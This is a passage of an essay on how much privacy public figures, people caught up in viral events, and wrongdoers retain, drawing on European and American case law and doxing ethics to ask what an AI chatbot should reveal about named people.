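| Consideration | What it means | In X's case |
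|---|---|---|
| Debate of general interest | whether the report adds to a discussion that matters to the public | people have some interest in learning about arrests and criminal trials |
| Fame and subject | how well known the person is, what role they play, and what the report is about | X starred as a police superintendent in a popular series, which made his arrest more interesting; the offence was fairly minor, but the arrest happened in public |
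| Earlier conduct | mainly how the person has dealt with the media | X had talked about his private life in interviews, so he could expect less privacy |
| Source and accuracy | how the journalists got the information and whether it is true | a prosecutor had confirmed the facts, and nobody disputed them |
| Content, form and consequences | how the report portrays the person, how far it spreads, and what follows | the articles covered the arrest and the sentence, not X's private life, and Germany had not shown serious consequences for him |
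| Severity of the sanction | how heavily the courts penalised the publisher | the penalties were lenient but could still discourage reporting |

The court ruled for *Bild* by twelve votes to five. The dissenters complained that German judges had already weighed much the same considerations and reached a reasonable answer. A Hamburg court had found that X was not exceptionally well known, and that nobody would have reported on the offence if an unknown person had committed it. The Strasbourg majority considered him famous enough to be a public figure. Judges who use the same list of considerations can therefore still disagree, even about how famous someone is.

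European judges protect some facts about public figures that American law probably would not. The European Court of Human Rights cited earlier decisions that a president's rumoured marital difficulties and a famous singer's money troubles were not matters of general interest. The American Law Institute lists divorces among the ordinary subjects of news. If OpenAI's exception for public figures lets a model discuss an actor's divorce, that exception is closer to the American view.

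### A person's "role in public life"

European law also applies to search engines, which resemble chatbots more than newspapers do because they answer questions about a named person. The leading case began when Mario Costeja González found that a search for his name led to an old newspaper notice. As EU Law Radar describes in *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*, the notice advertised an auction of his property to pay social security debts.

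In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such results from searches for their name. According to an extract published by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a person's rights normally outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information that way. The public's interest can prevail for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life. The sensitivity of the information also matters, as the Berlin research institute HIIG explains in *The right to be forgotten in the digital age*.

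After a successful request, the page stays on the web, and people can still find it with other search terms. The ruling thus restores some of the practical obscurity that search engines removed.

Google has to make these decisions itself, much as a chatbot's developer does. Its *Right to be Forgotten Overview* says it draws on guidelines from European data protection regulators. It defines public figures as people with influence because of their position, such as politicians, celebrities, and business or religious leaders. Besides whether someone is a public figure, Google's reviewers consider how closely the information relates to that person's public role. They are more likely to keep criticism of an architect's buildings in search results than details of the architect's personal life.

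Google is also less likely to remove results about people in important public roles, such as election candidates and senior officials, and almost never removes any about a head of government. When someone leaves a public role, Google's reviewers consider how senior they were, how long ago they left and what they do now. The reviewers are much more willing to remove sensitive information, such as facts about health, especially if the person never agreed to publish it.

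*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) gives figures on how these decisions turn out. The researchers work at Google and had access to every request. The table covers January 2016 to May 2019. The removal requests came from the people being searched for, or from someone acting for them.

| Who asked for removal | Web addresses reviewed | Share removed |
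|---|---|---|
| Children under 18 | 104,976 | 77.2% |
| Private individuals | 1,582,249 | 46.5% |
| Public figures outside government | 74,602 | 37.7% |
| Politicians and government officials | 65,933 | 13.2% |

Google's removal rate was only about 9 percentage points lower for celebrities and other public figures outside government than for private people, but 33 points lower for politicians. This is consistent with holding office reducing privacy far more than fame alone, though the groups probably asked about different things. Bertram and colleagues found that removal rates ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the type of information, with political platforms near the bottom and medical facts near the top. Politicians presumably ask more often for the removal of political pages, which would lower their rate even if Google ignored who they were.

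Politicians and officials make a small share of the requests to remove pages from Google's search results. In *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, which runs to February 2025, Google counts about 24,000 requests from them since 2016, compared with about 1.23 million from private individuals. Google had delisted 51.3% of all the web addresses it had reviewed since 2014.

Individual decisions show more clearly how a public role interacts with the type of information. A Bulgarian politician asked Google to remove eleven pages about allegedly illegal professional practice, some of which also mentioned the politician's sexual orientation. Google kept all eleven because of the politician's current public role, though the politician had already disclosed the orientation in a book. In another case, Google's reviewers removed three results about someone who had left politics over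 a drug scandal, because the pages revealed the person's home addresses, which, unlike the scandal, were not a matter of public interest.

### Holding powerful people to account

The best reason to give famous people less privacy is that some of them have power over others. A senator makes laws and spends public money, and voters can't judge her work without knowing how she votes, whom she meets and who pays for her campaigns. This justifies sharing information tied to her role.

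Fame doesn't by itself justify giving out a politician's home address, which reveals nothing about how she does her job. A U.S. senator must live in the state that elects her, so voters may want to check which state she lives in, but they don't need her exact address to know that. If a lobbyist might have bought her the house, voters need to know who paid and how much. A reporter may need the address to investigate, but readers can understand the findings without it. The reporter's need doesn't justify a chatbot giving the address to everyone who asks.

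A leader's illness is very personal, but it may determine whether the leader can govern. The European Court of Human Rights considered this conflict in a case about a book on the French president François Mitterrand's health, published by his former doctor. The court held that, as time passed, the public's interest in Mitterrand's two seven-year terms increasingly outweighed medical confidentiality, and it found that France had violated freedom of expression. Prince Rainier's illness mattered for a similar reason.

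We can't decide what accountability covers from a list of private topics. A senator's dementia would bear on her office, while a skin condition would not. Even with dementia, voters need to know whether she can still do the work, which doesn't require her full medical file. Opponents may also call any illness relevant, so the person who wants to reveal it should have to explain how it affects the job.

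Accountability is a much weaker argument against the actor's privacy. He can't tax or imprison anyone, and people who dislike him can stop watching his films. If he runs a production company, how he treats its staff may matter, but that is because he is an employer. Germany's Constitutional Court made a broader argument in Caroline's first case, and the European Court of Human Rights quoted it in 2004. The German court argued that celebrities embody values and ways of life that others copy or reject, so the public may want to know whether they live up to their image.

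That argument has some force against an actor who campaigns against drugs while taking them, but less against one who has never told anybody how to live. Playing a policeman on television is not the same as preaching about crime. The argument also has no bearing on whether an actor's home address should stay private.

### Consent and the power to answer back

People also argue that the famous agreed to be watched. Judge Zupančič made this point in Caroline's first case, though he too ruled in her favour. He wrote that anyone who willingly steps onto the public stage can't claim to be a private person entitled to anonymity. A senator asked people to vote for her, and an actor asked them to buy tickets, so neither can object when strangers discuss their work.

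But consenting to one kind of attention doesn't mean consenting to every kind. Hogan talked about sex in public, but that didn't mean he agreed to let millions of people watch him have it. In X's case, the European Court of Human Rights gave weight to his earlier interviews, but it also said that cooperating with the press can't deprive someone of all protection. The senator agreed to let voters question her, and they can do that at her office. An actor who invites a magazine to photograph his kitchen shows readers what it looks like without telling them where it is.

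Intrusion isn't right just because famous people may well have expected it when they chose their careers. If expecting it counted as accepting it, actors would have less reason to complain the more often photographers followed them home. Zupančič himself warned that reasoning from what people can reasonably expect may become circular.

The argument from consent also fits some famous people badly. Caroline was born into a ruling family. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* describes a child prodigy who lectured to mathematicians at twelve, came to hate publicity, and took an obscure job as a clerk. Twenty years later a magazine tracked him down and reported where he was, what work he did and how he lived. The *Restatement* does not count this as an invasion of privacy. That result is hard to defend on the basis of consent, because he became famous as a child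 and had spent his adult life trying to withdraw.

Finally, famous people can answer back. A senator can call a press conference to deny a false rumour, and an actor can quickly reach millions of followers, while a private person may have no way to correct the story. This is a good reason to worry less about false or unfair claims against famous people, but it applies poorly to true private facts, because a reply can't make people forget them. A reply may even make things worse by confirming them, for example if the senator acknowledges that a published address is hers.

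A rich actor can reduce the risk from a leaked address by hiring guards or moving house, though he also has more strangers looking for him. Many senators and most local politicians can't afford this. Relatives who share the address usually hold no office and have no following. In Princess Caroline of Monaco's first case, Germany's Constitutional Court gave extra protection to photographs of her with her children, though it allowed most of those that showed her without them.

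## Does being caught up in the news reduce it?

Unlike a senator or an actor, the woman in the viral video did not choose public life, and neither did the shop assistant she shouted at. Under American law, both women have probably lost some privacy anyway.

### Heroes, villains and victims

The American Law Institute calls such people *involuntary public figures*. They didn't seek publicity or consent to it, but they have become legitimate subjects of public interest "through their own conduct or otherwise". The category includes criminals and suspects, as well as crime victims, witnesses, and people involved in accidents, disasters or court cases. Publishers are allowed to satisfy the public's curiosity about "its heroes, leaders, villains and victims", and about the people close to them.

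Some of the institute's examples are harsh. In one, thugs murder a man in front of his wife, and a newspaper prints her picture. In another, a customer goes into a shop to buy a cigar just as police raid it for gambling, and a television company broadcasts the police questioning him. Neither the widow nor the customer can sue for invasion of privacy.

The rule therefore depends on public interest, not on whether readers despise the marcher at the hate rally or pity the widow. This is impartial, but it is hard on victims, who lose protection without having done anything.

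Under the institute's rule of reasonable proportion, publishers may still reveal more about a murderer than about a crash victim. This is because an accused murderer's life history may bear on his guilt or motives, not because murderers deserve exposure. A crash victim's life history usually explains nothing about the crash. The institute says only that it "may be" an invasion of privacy for a reporter investigating a crash to reveal that the injured woman lives with a man who isn't her husband.

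People can lose a great deal when a heroic act puts them in the news. In September 1975 Oliver Sipple, a former marine, grabbed Sara Jane Moore's arm as she tried to shoot President Gerald Ford in San Francisco. Two days later a newspaper columnist hinted that Sipple was gay, and papers around the country picked up the story. Sipple said his parents and siblings first learned he was gay from these reports, and that his family abandoned him.

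He sued and lost in *Sipple v. Chronicle Publishing Co.* (1984). The California appeals judges pointed out that hundreds of people in several cities already knew he was gay. They also found the reports newsworthy, because Sipple's courage contradicted a stereotype of gay men as timid, and because people were asking whether prejudice explained Ford's delay in thanking him. When Sipple objected that he hadn't saved the president in order to become a public figure, the judges cited the institute's passage on heroes and victims.

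Their first reason is weak if Nissenbaum is right that privacy depends on who receives the information. Sipple was open about his sexuality among gay people in San Francisco, but his family didn't know. The second reason is better, since prejudice in the White House would matter to the public. But the public's interest was in Ford's conduct, and the discussion harmed Sipple.

### William Sidis

The American Law Institute's story of a child prodigy who became a clerk closely follows the life of William James Sidis. In 1910, when he was eleven, Sidis lectured to distinguished mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies, and newspapers made him famous. After graduating from Harvard at sixteen, he tried to live quietly, sometimes hiding who he was, and took clerical jobs that didn't require his mathematical talent.

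On 14 August 1937 *The New Yorker* published an article about Sidis in its series "Where Are They Now?". The writer described his early fame, his breakdown, his revulsion at his former life, his skill with an adding machine and his collection of streetcar transfers. The writer had interviewed him in his rented room in a shabby part of Boston, and commented at length on the mess, his curious laugh and the way he spoke. The article was subtitled "April Fool" because he was born on 1 April.

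Sidis sued the publisher. In *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940), the Second Circuit called the article "merciless in its dissection of intimate details" and a "ruthless exposure" of a man who had sought seclusion. The judges seem to have felt sorry for him, but they also noted that nobody disputed the facts and that the writer's manner wasn't unfriendly.

The judges compared Sidis's claim with the 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis that began American privacy law. Warren and Brandeis would have let the press examine private matters that bore on someone's fitness for public office, but would have protected most other private matters. The judges conceded that the magazine had invaded Sidis's privacy by that standard, but they declined to adopt it. They would allow at least "limited scrutiny" of the private life of anyone who had become a public figure, willingly or not.

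Sidis had been a public figure in 1910, and the judges thought the public could still legitimately want to know, 27 years later, whether he had fulfilled his early promise. Their decision would have been the same even if he had already hated the attention as a boy, or if the magazine had acted out of malice. They allowed for one possible exception, for revelations so intimate and unwarranted "as to outrage the community's notions of decency", but thought truthful comments on a public figure's dress, speech and habits would not usually go that far.

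Sidis appealed again, but the U.S. Supreme Court issued a one-sentence order declining to hear his case (*Sidis v. F-R Publishing Corp*, 1940). His separate libel claim had not yet gone to trial when the appeals court ruled.

The judges' reasoning justifies much less than they allowed. It supports telling readers who wondered what had become of the prodigy that he was a clerk who no longer did mathematics, but not describing his laugh or the state of his room. The judges ruled on the article as a whole, so they allowed every detail the writer had noticed because readers had a good reason to ask about some of Sidis's life.

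### The crash on Interstate 10

In *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc.* (1998), the California Supreme Court looked more closely at how each private detail related to the story. On 24 June 1990, a car carrying Ruth Shulman, her son Wayne and two other relatives flew off Interstate 10 and landed upside down in a ditch. The car pinned Ruth underneath, and rescuers cut her and Wayne free. The accident left Ruth paraplegic.

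A rescue helicopter brought a flight nurse, Laura Carnahan, and a cameraman who worked for a television producer. Carnahan wore a wireless microphone that picked up her conversations with Ruth. While rescuers worked, Ruth asked whether she was dreaming. As they loaded her into the helicopter, she said, "I just want to die." The cameraman kept filming during the flight to the hospital.

Three months later the producers broadcast a nine-minute segment about the rescue. Ruth was in her hospital room when Wayne phoned to tell her their accident was on television. She hadn't known anyone had recorded her. Viewers heard her first name and her voice but saw her face only briefly, behind an oxygen mask.

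Ruth and Wayne sued over the broadcast and over how the producers had obtained the material. For the broadcast claim, the justices used a two-part test for private people whom events have made newsworthy. The publisher isn't liable if the private facts are logically related to the newsworthy subject and their intrusiveness isn't greatly out of proportion to their relevance.

The producers passed both parts of the test. The Shulmans had already conceded that road accidents and publicly provided rescue services were matters of public interest. The justices added that the story was largely about Carnahan, whose job included calming and questioning badly injured people while she treated them. Ruth's confusion and despair were relevant because they showed viewers how difficult that was. The justices didn't think the pictures were lurid, and they didn't think the words were so personal that the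 intrusion outweighed their relevance.

Ruth and Wayne argued that viewers could have understood the rescue without seeing her suffer. That is probably true, but the justices did not require every detail to be necessary. They thought a judge who cut unnecessary details would be acting as the programme's editor.

The claim about how the producers got their material survived. It was for *intrusion*, which means entering someone's private place or conversation in a highly offensive way, whether or not anyone publishes the result. The justices held that the cameraman could film at the crash site, where people expect journalists. But no law or custom lets journalists ride in an ambulance without the patient's consent, and patients may reasonably expect that nobody is secretly recording what they tell a nurse. The justices ruled that a jury could find both the microphone and the filming in the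 helicopter highly offensive. Wanting a good story did not excuse the producers, because the First Amendment protects publishing the news far more than gathering it.

Five of the seven justices supported each result, and a different pair dissented from each. Justice Chin thought the producers had merely recorded a newsworthy event and should have won on intrusion too. Justice Brown thought the public had no legitimate interest in hearing what Ruth said just after her injury, and would have let a jury consider the claim about the broadcast.

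A chatbot's developer could also consider separately whether a fact is relevant and how it became available. If Ruth's words had reached the web through the hidden recording, a model that checked only their relevance would repeat them, even though her best reason for objecting would be that they were recorded secretly.

### Who decides what counts as news?

If a fact is newsworthy because newspapers print facts like it, then almost everything newspapers print is newsworthy. The American Law Institute comes close to accepting this circular reasoning when it admits that publishers have largely defined news for themselves. The judges in Sidis's case similarly thought it unwise to stop the press from printing what neighbours gossip about anyway.

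Some courts have gone further. *The Tort that Refuses to Go Away* (1999), a law review article, describes a "leave-it-to-the-press" approach under which anything the media print is newsworthy by definition. People can still sue in theory, but it is hard to see how they could win.

Some reply that judges can rely on the community's sense of decency, but that sense shifts as newspapers print more gossip. Critics also complain that nobody can predict what a judge or jury will find indecent.

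The California Supreme Court had a better reply, which was to ask how the fact related to the event. An editor can make a car crash news by reporting it, but that doesn't connect the driver's divorce to the crash. The court saw problems with both meanings of "newsworthy". If the word meant only that many people were interested, the right to sue would disappear, since publishers rarely print what nobody wants to read. If it meant only that their interest was legitimate, judges would become guardians of public taste.

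The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes two cases in which this distinction helped someone. In 1942 the Missouri Supreme Court held that a woman's rare eating disorder was newsworthy but her identity was not. In 1983 a California appeals court held that a newspaper had no newsworthy reason to reveal that a college's student president was transgender, because this had nothing to do with her ability to do the job.

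The reply is still partly circular, because editors also choose what a story is about. Ruth's despair was relevant to a programme about what nurses go through, but would have been less relevant to one about road safety. Brown gave a more troubling example, in which a producer makes a programme about why victims of sexual assault don't report it and broadcasts a secret recording of one victim explaining her reasons to her therapist. Brown thought the recording would pass the majority's test. The majority could answer that the intrusion is greatly disproportionate, but that answer relies entirely on the second part of the test, and "greatly disproportionate" is nearly as vague as "indecent".

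Justice Kennard agreed with the result but worried that any court that decides which interests are legitimate is punishing true speech because of its content, which may be unconstitutional. That worry explains why the majority deferred so much to editors. It applies much less to an AI developer, which isn't using the government's power to punish speech when it decides what its own model should reveal. A developer can therefore apply the California test more strictly than a court would, for instance by asking whether a detail is needed and not only whether it is related.

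### The woman in the viral video

The label "public figure" doesn't help much with someone like the woman in the video. Courts also use "involuntary public figure" in libel law, where public figures have a harder time suing over false statements. *A Family Affair* (Strasser, 2013) describes confusion and inconsistency in how lower courts apply the idea in libel cases. The California test is more useful because it lets us sort the facts about her without first deciding whether she is a public figure.

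Suppose people watching the video are arguing about how customers treat shop workers. What she said and what happened before and after the clip are clearly relevant. If a longer recording showed the shop assistant insulting her first, that would matter a great deal. A recent conviction for attacking another shop worker would also be relevant, but one for tax evasion would not.

Her job is usually irrelevant, unless she ran the chain that owned the shop or was there on her employer's business. Her home address fails the first part of the test no matter how many people have watched the video, because where she lives doesn't help anyone understand what she did.

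A health condition is a harder case. If she has dementia, that may explain the outburst better than anything else, so it passes the first part of the test. But it is also among the most private facts about her, and strangers can decide not to condemn her without knowing her diagnosis. I am inclined to say it fails the second part unless she or her family chooses to reveal it.

Her name is the hardest fact to decide on. The argument about shop workers doesn't depend on who she is, so a strict reading of the test would leave her name out, as the Missouri court did for the woman with the eating disorder. An American newspaper could probably print it anyway, since courts give editors so much discretion over what to print. But her name does more damage than most related facts, because a stranger can use it to search for her address, her employer and her children.

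The shop assistant, who is also in the video, did nothing wrong, but she is as much an involuntary public figure as the woman who shouted at her. If a model withheld only the shop assistant's name, that decision would be based on sympathy, or on a view about what wrongdoers deserve, rather than on the rule about public interest.

The California justices deferred to "reporters and editors", but no reporter or editor chose to make this event news. A stranger filmed it, perhaps cut it, and posted it, and millions of others passed it on. Their views and shares show that people are interested, but the justices found that interest alone doesn't make something "newsworthy". If a model judged how public someone is by counting web pages, its reasoning would be circular in the same way, because every angry post about the woman would make her seem more public.

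Events that strangers make famous can still be important. If a bystander films a police officer beating a suspect, the officer's name and disciplinary record matter to the public even if no newspaper has reported the beating. But when no editor has chosen to cover an event, there is one less reason to assume it matters, so someone has to work out what public question it raises.

American privacy law also fits chatbots badly because the American Law Institute requires *publicity*, which means telling the public at large rather than one person or a small group. Grok's public replies on X might qualify. A chatbot that privately gave the woman's medical history to a million people, one at a time, might not give it publicity in any of those conversations. Some judges have relaxed the requirement. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), an Illinois appeals court let an employee sue after her co-workers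 learned of her mastectomy, because exposure to people one knows can be as devastating as exposure to the public. Likewise, a chatbot could harm the woman in the video more by telling one of her co-workers than by telling thousands of strangers.

### Manufactured controversy

Calling someone "controversial" doesn't settle whether the public is entitled to know more about them, though people often use the word as if it did. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar assumption in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs thanking God for dead soldiers. They stood about 1,000 feet away, on public land, and followed police instructions. Snyder's father saw only the tops of the signs on his way to the funeral and read them later on the news. A jury awarded him $2.9 million in compensation,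 plus $8 million in punitive damages that the trial judge cut to $2.1 million.

The Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the church. The majority repeated an earlier holding that a statement's "inappropriate or controversial character" is irrelevant to whether it deals with a matter of public concern. The signs dealt with such matters, including homosexuality in the military and scandals among Catholic clergy. The majority also feared that a jury told to punish "outrageous" speech would punish opinions it disliked.

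The ruling protects unpopular speakers, but it doesn't decide how much the press may reveal about people in a controversy. The trial judge had dismissed the father's separate claim about private facts before the trial. Still, the ruling treats a public subject as public even when speech about it offends people, and by the same reasoning, anger at a person shouldn't make their private matters public. The justices' example of a purely private matter was an individual's credit report, which would presumably remain private even if a crowd became furious with that individual.

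Snyder's father had also argued that the church was using public issues as cover for an attack on his family. This is a serious objection to any rule that reduces privacy during a controversy, because someone could start a controversy to reduce another person's privacy. The majority didn't think the church had used public issues as cover. The church had been making the same complaints for over twenty years, at nearly 600 funerals, and had no earlier quarrel with the family. The majority's reasoning suggests that speech might get less protection if the speaker invented a public issue to disguise a private attack.

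Justice Alito, the only dissenter, thought the majority had missed how the church's strategy worked. The church had announced its plans in a press release, which he said turned a private funeral into a "tumultuous media event". He said the church picked grieving families because their pain attracted cameras, and had won radio time by agreeing to cancel protests. He did not think the lack of personal malice excused the church, because a calculated attack on a stranger might be worse than one made in the heat of a quarrel.

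Justice Breyer joined the majority but considered a hypothetical case closer to the ones a chatbot faces, in which someone who wants attention for a political view reveals the most intimate details of a private person's life, knowing this will cause severe distress. He didn't think the ruling left states powerless to protect the victim.

A requester can do something similar on a small scale. Suppose he accuses his neighbour of stealing from a charity collection, gets a few hundred angry replies, and asks a chatbot for background on "the woman at the centre of the charity scandal". If the chatbot searches the web, it will find the scandal he has just created. The chatbot should therefore look for something that would concern the public even without his campaign, such as a police investigation or money missing from the charity's accounts.

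Sometimes the AI won't be able to tell an honest whistleblower's first post from a malicious one. The California test limits the damage from a mistake. Even if the neighbour did take the money, her role in the collection would be relevant, but her home address and medical history would not.

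## Does wrongdoing forfeit privacy?

If the neighbour did steal from the charity, many people would feel she deserves less privacy than an honest person. Losing a right through one's own wrongdoing is called *forfeiture*. The American rules on newsworthiness don't rely on it, since they treat victims and wrongdoers much alike.

The case for forfeiture starts from punishment. A court can lock up a thief for years without violating her rights, although locking up an innocent person would violate theirs. Most people value their liberty more than their privacy, so it would be strange if a thief could forfeit her liberty but never any of her privacy.

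Privacy also helps people get away with wrongdoing. A swindler whose past stays secret can find new victims, and a man who torments strangers under a false name can continue until someone identifies him. If he keeps all his privacy, he benefits from a rule he doesn't follow.

But much of this doesn't need forfeiture. The theft concerns the charity and its donors as well as the neighbour, so she never had the sole right to keep it private. Forfeiture matters only if it lets people reveal facts she could otherwise have kept private, such as her debts or address.

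### Three kinds of doxing

The philosopher Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, distinguishes three kinds of exposure by what the target loses.

| Kind | What it reveals | What the target loses | Can wrongdoing justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deanonymising | who an anonymous person is | anonymity | sometimes |
| Targeting | where to find the person | obscurity | no |
| Delegitimising | intimate facts that make the person look bad | credibility | sometimes |

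Douglas puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expose someone. The exposer must show that the target did something wrong and that the wrongdoing affects the public's welfare, since curiosity isn't enough. The exposer may reveal only what is needed to establish the wrongdoing, and the public benefit must outweigh the foreseeable harm. Exposure meant to intimidate the target is unacceptable whatever the target did.

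One of his examples is medical ghostwriting. Drug companies sometimes design and run a study, then publish it under the name of a consenting researcher who seems independent. Doctors use such studies to choose treatments, so the public has a good reason to know who did the work, but not where the researcher lives.

Douglas finds the case of "Violentacrez" harder. Under that name, a volunteer Reddit moderator helped run forums for pictures of underage girls and of women photographed without their knowledge. In 2012 Gawker revealed who he was, and he lost his job. Douglas thinks the public had an interest in stopping some of what he posted, but points out that Reddit could simply have removed it.

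On Douglas's account, the wrongdoer still has a claim to privacy, but the public's need to know can outweigh it, so this isn't a forfeiture theory. The philosopher Peter Brian Barry criticised the account in "Doxing Racists" (2021). According to *Doxing Ethics* (Naskali, Rantanen and colleagues, 2024), he objected that Douglas's way of weighing consequences is unclear and that Douglas doesn't explicitly say what makes a public interest "compelling". The Reddit case suggests that Barry has a point, because two people could apply Douglas's conditions to it carefully and disagree.

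Naskali and colleagues try to fill the gap by listing who gains and who loses from each kind of doxing, including the target's family. They are more open than Douglas to revealing someone's location if doing so would prevent a school shooting or a terrorist attack. But people can then give the location to the police without publishing it.

### The forfeiture argument

Barry's article also discusses the forfeiture theory of punishment, whose best-known recent defender is Christopher Heath Wellman. According to this theory, the state may punish an offender because the offender has forfeited the right not to be punished. Good consequences alone don't justify punishment, since jailing an innocent person might also deter crime.

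Applied to the marcher at the hate rally, an argument from forfeiture could go like this:

1. People normally have a right not to have strangers publish their identity.
2. Someone who wrongs others can forfeit some rights.
3. By marching against an ethnic minority, the marcher wrongs its members, even though the march is legal.
4. He thereby forfeits his right to remain an anonymous marcher.
5. So a stranger who names him doesn't violate his rights.

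Some people would reject the first step in this case, because the marcher showed his face in public. After the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, MEL Magazine saw some truth in the claim that someone who stands among extremists in front of a news photographer has doxed himself. Pacific Standard's *Why It’s Important to Name the Nazis* denied that naming people from such pictures is doxing at all, but also described the marchers as having "surrendered their right to anonymity". These two claims are hard to reconcile, since nobody can surrender a right they didn't have. The second is more plausible, because thousands of people may see a man's face at a rally without learning who he is.

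The best support for the third step is Lim's *Public Shaming as Moral Self-Defence*. Lim argues that some wrongs attack a person's moral standing, meaning their recognition as an equal by others and by themselves. Hate speech does this openly, and it threatens everyone in the targeted group, including people who weren't there. If nobody objects, bystanders and members of the group may come to believe that this treatment is acceptable. Lim concludes that publicly criticising the wrongdoer can be self-defence, even when it harms him.

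Philosophers disagree about when an attacker loses protection against self-defence. Some think posing a threat is enough, some think the attacker must be morally responsible for the threat, and others think he must be to blame for it. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is at the rally because his father made him go. He adds to the crowd that threatens the minority, so he might forfeit his anonymity on the first view. He probably wouldn't if forfeiture requires blame, but a photograph doesn't show why he came.

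Even if every step is right, forfeiture only removes the marcher's own complaint against being named. It doesn't give anyone a reason to name him. Naming him could still be pointless, or bad for his children, who have forfeited nothing. The Nation's *The Problem With Public Shaming* argues that unmasking racists may feel like justice but doesn't bring social progress. If that is true, a stranger could name him without violating his rights and still do more harm than good.

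The Prindle Institute (2017), an ethics centre, raises a different worry, that denying privacy to some people may erode it for everyone. Anonymity protects people who hold unpopular views, whether or not those views are right. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to hand over its members' names, because members who had been identified had lost jobs and faced threats. Defenders of forfeiture can correctly answer that those members had done nothing wrong and so had forfeited nothing. But many white Alabamians at the time would have disagreed, and they were the people who would have acted on the list.

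### What the marcher loses, and for how long

The argument's fourth step covers only the marcher's anonymity. A driver who speeds may lose his licence, but he doesn't lose the confidentiality of his medical records. Similarly, the marcher used the anonymity of a crowd to do wrong, so it makes some sense that he should lose that anonymity, but his home address has no such connection to the march.

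American legislators have also singled out home addresses. Seven states had laws against doxing by the end of 2021, and *Thinking Outside the Dox* (2022) notes that lawmakers generally defined it as spreading someone's home contact information. Lurie later counted more than a dozen.

Defenders of doxing might reply that a family from the minority would want to know if the marcher lived next door. That is understandable, but a family that already knows its neighbour could identify him from his name alone. Publishing his address would also reveal where he lives to anyone who wants to hurt him.

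In practice, it is hard to reveal someone's name without exposing other private details. Douglas warns that deanonymising someone makes the other two kinds of doxing easier, and AI agents have since made it cheap to build a profile from a name. Someone who thinks the marcher has forfeited only his anonymity should therefore count the likely discovery of his address against naming him.

It is also unclear how much a wrongdoer should suffer. A judge sets a thief's fine or prison term, but nobody sets a limit when thousands of strangers react to the name of someone who has been exposed. The American Mind's *Just Dox Theory*, a conservative essay, argues that doxing campaigns should be proportionate. It discusses a headmaster who lost his job after someone revealed that he had posted racist remarks under a pseudonym. Defenders of the exposure can say that parents were entitled to know this about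 the head of their children's school, and that employers may choose whom they employ. It may be reasonable for any one employer to reject him, but if every employer does, his punishment never ends.

*Where Are They Now?* (Amarasingam and Galloway, 2024) draws on interviews with ten former members of the far right who had been doxed. One had built an audience of 700,000 on TikTok with videos about anime. About two years after he left the movement, people exposed him and wrongly claimed he was still in it, because an old quotation remained on his Facebook page. He lost his sponsors. Another had been a member for only a few months when his face appeared across the news. Universities have repeatedly rejected his PhD applications, and he was told directly that the exposure had made it harder to pursue a doctorate.

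Some of the effects were good. The second man also called the exposure "kind of a forceful correction", and the first said that without it he wouldn't have joined a group that helps people leave the far right. But a third man enjoyed the fame, which let him join more violent groups without the usual vetting. All ten had left the movement by the time of the interviews, so the study can't show how often doxing makes people stay. It does show that exposure can last much longer than the conduct that prompted it.

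### Who may act on it

Even if a burglar forfeits some of his rights, a passer-by may not lock him in a cellar. Most people think only a court may punish him, partly because a court has to hear his side first. A defender of forfeiture therefore has to explain why a stranger may punish the marcher on social media.

The obvious reply is that no court will punish him, because the march was legal, so someone else has to object if society is going to treat racism as wrong. Lim replies more specifically that if public shaming only enforced social norms, it wouldn't matter much who did it, but self-defence gives victims a special reason to speak for themselves. Members of the minority can have this reason too, and sometimes friends or others acting on their behalf can as well.

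This is a clearer reason to denounce the march than to search for the marcher's name. A woman from the minority can say publicly that the marchers are wrong and that she is their equal without knowing who any of them are. If her colleague marched, though, she may have a good reason to name him, because he has to treat her as an equal at work. The argument is much weaker for a stranger who enjoys exposing people.

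People on opposite sides can also use the same argument against each other. *Doxing* (Molas, 2024) summarises research on the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, where protesters published personal information about police officers and eventually about their families. Government supporters then did the same to protesters. The protesters justified this as a way to punish a powerful police force, and the government's supporters justified it as a way to protect society from rioters. The legal scholar Anne Cheung, whose work Molas also reviews, proposes a public interest defence for disclosures genuinely meant to hold officials accountable. This defence would cover revealing an officer's misconduct but not publishing his children's names.

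After the Charlottesville rally, Logan Smith used the Twitter account @YesYoureRacist to identify people who had attended. Gilmour's *8chan trolls dox @YesYoureRacist, the Twitter account doxing neo-Nazis* reports that far-right users responded by publishing Smith's own address and phone numbers, and that he received death threats. They were wrong to do this even if they sincerely believed he had wronged the marchers. But a rule that lets people expose anyone they judge to be a wrongdoer gives them no reason to doubt themselves.

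Douglas suggests that anyone who exposes a person should do so under their own name, so that others can hold them accountable too. Smith and the journalists who named Violentacrez met this condition. A chatbot user usually doesn't, because the target never learns who asked. The chatbot itself can't claim self-defence, because it isn't a victim of the march, and it usually can't check whether the requester could claim it.

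### The wrong man

One photograph from Charlottesville showed a bearded marcher in an "Arkansas Engineering" T-shirt. People online mistook him for an engineering professor at the University of Arkansas who looked a little like him. The professor had spent that evening at an art museum in Arkansas, more than a thousand miles away. Strangers sent the professor abusive messages, posted his home address and demanded that the university fire him. He and his wife hid at a colleague's house.

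He wasn't the only one. A driver killed a woman at the rally with his car, and some people used the car's real but outdated ownership history to trace it to a family in Michigan who had sold it years earlier. They named the family's son as the killer, and the family received threats.

Forfeiture can't justify what happened to these people, because they had done nothing to forfeit their privacy. Someone who justifies doxing by its consequences can say that the benefits outweighed the mistakes, but a forfeiture theorist can't justify violating an innocent man's privacy that way. Lim likewise accepts that self-defence can't justify harming someone who seems to be a threat but isn't. At most, the people who named the professor could ask forgiveness for an honest mistake, and only if they had checked carefully.

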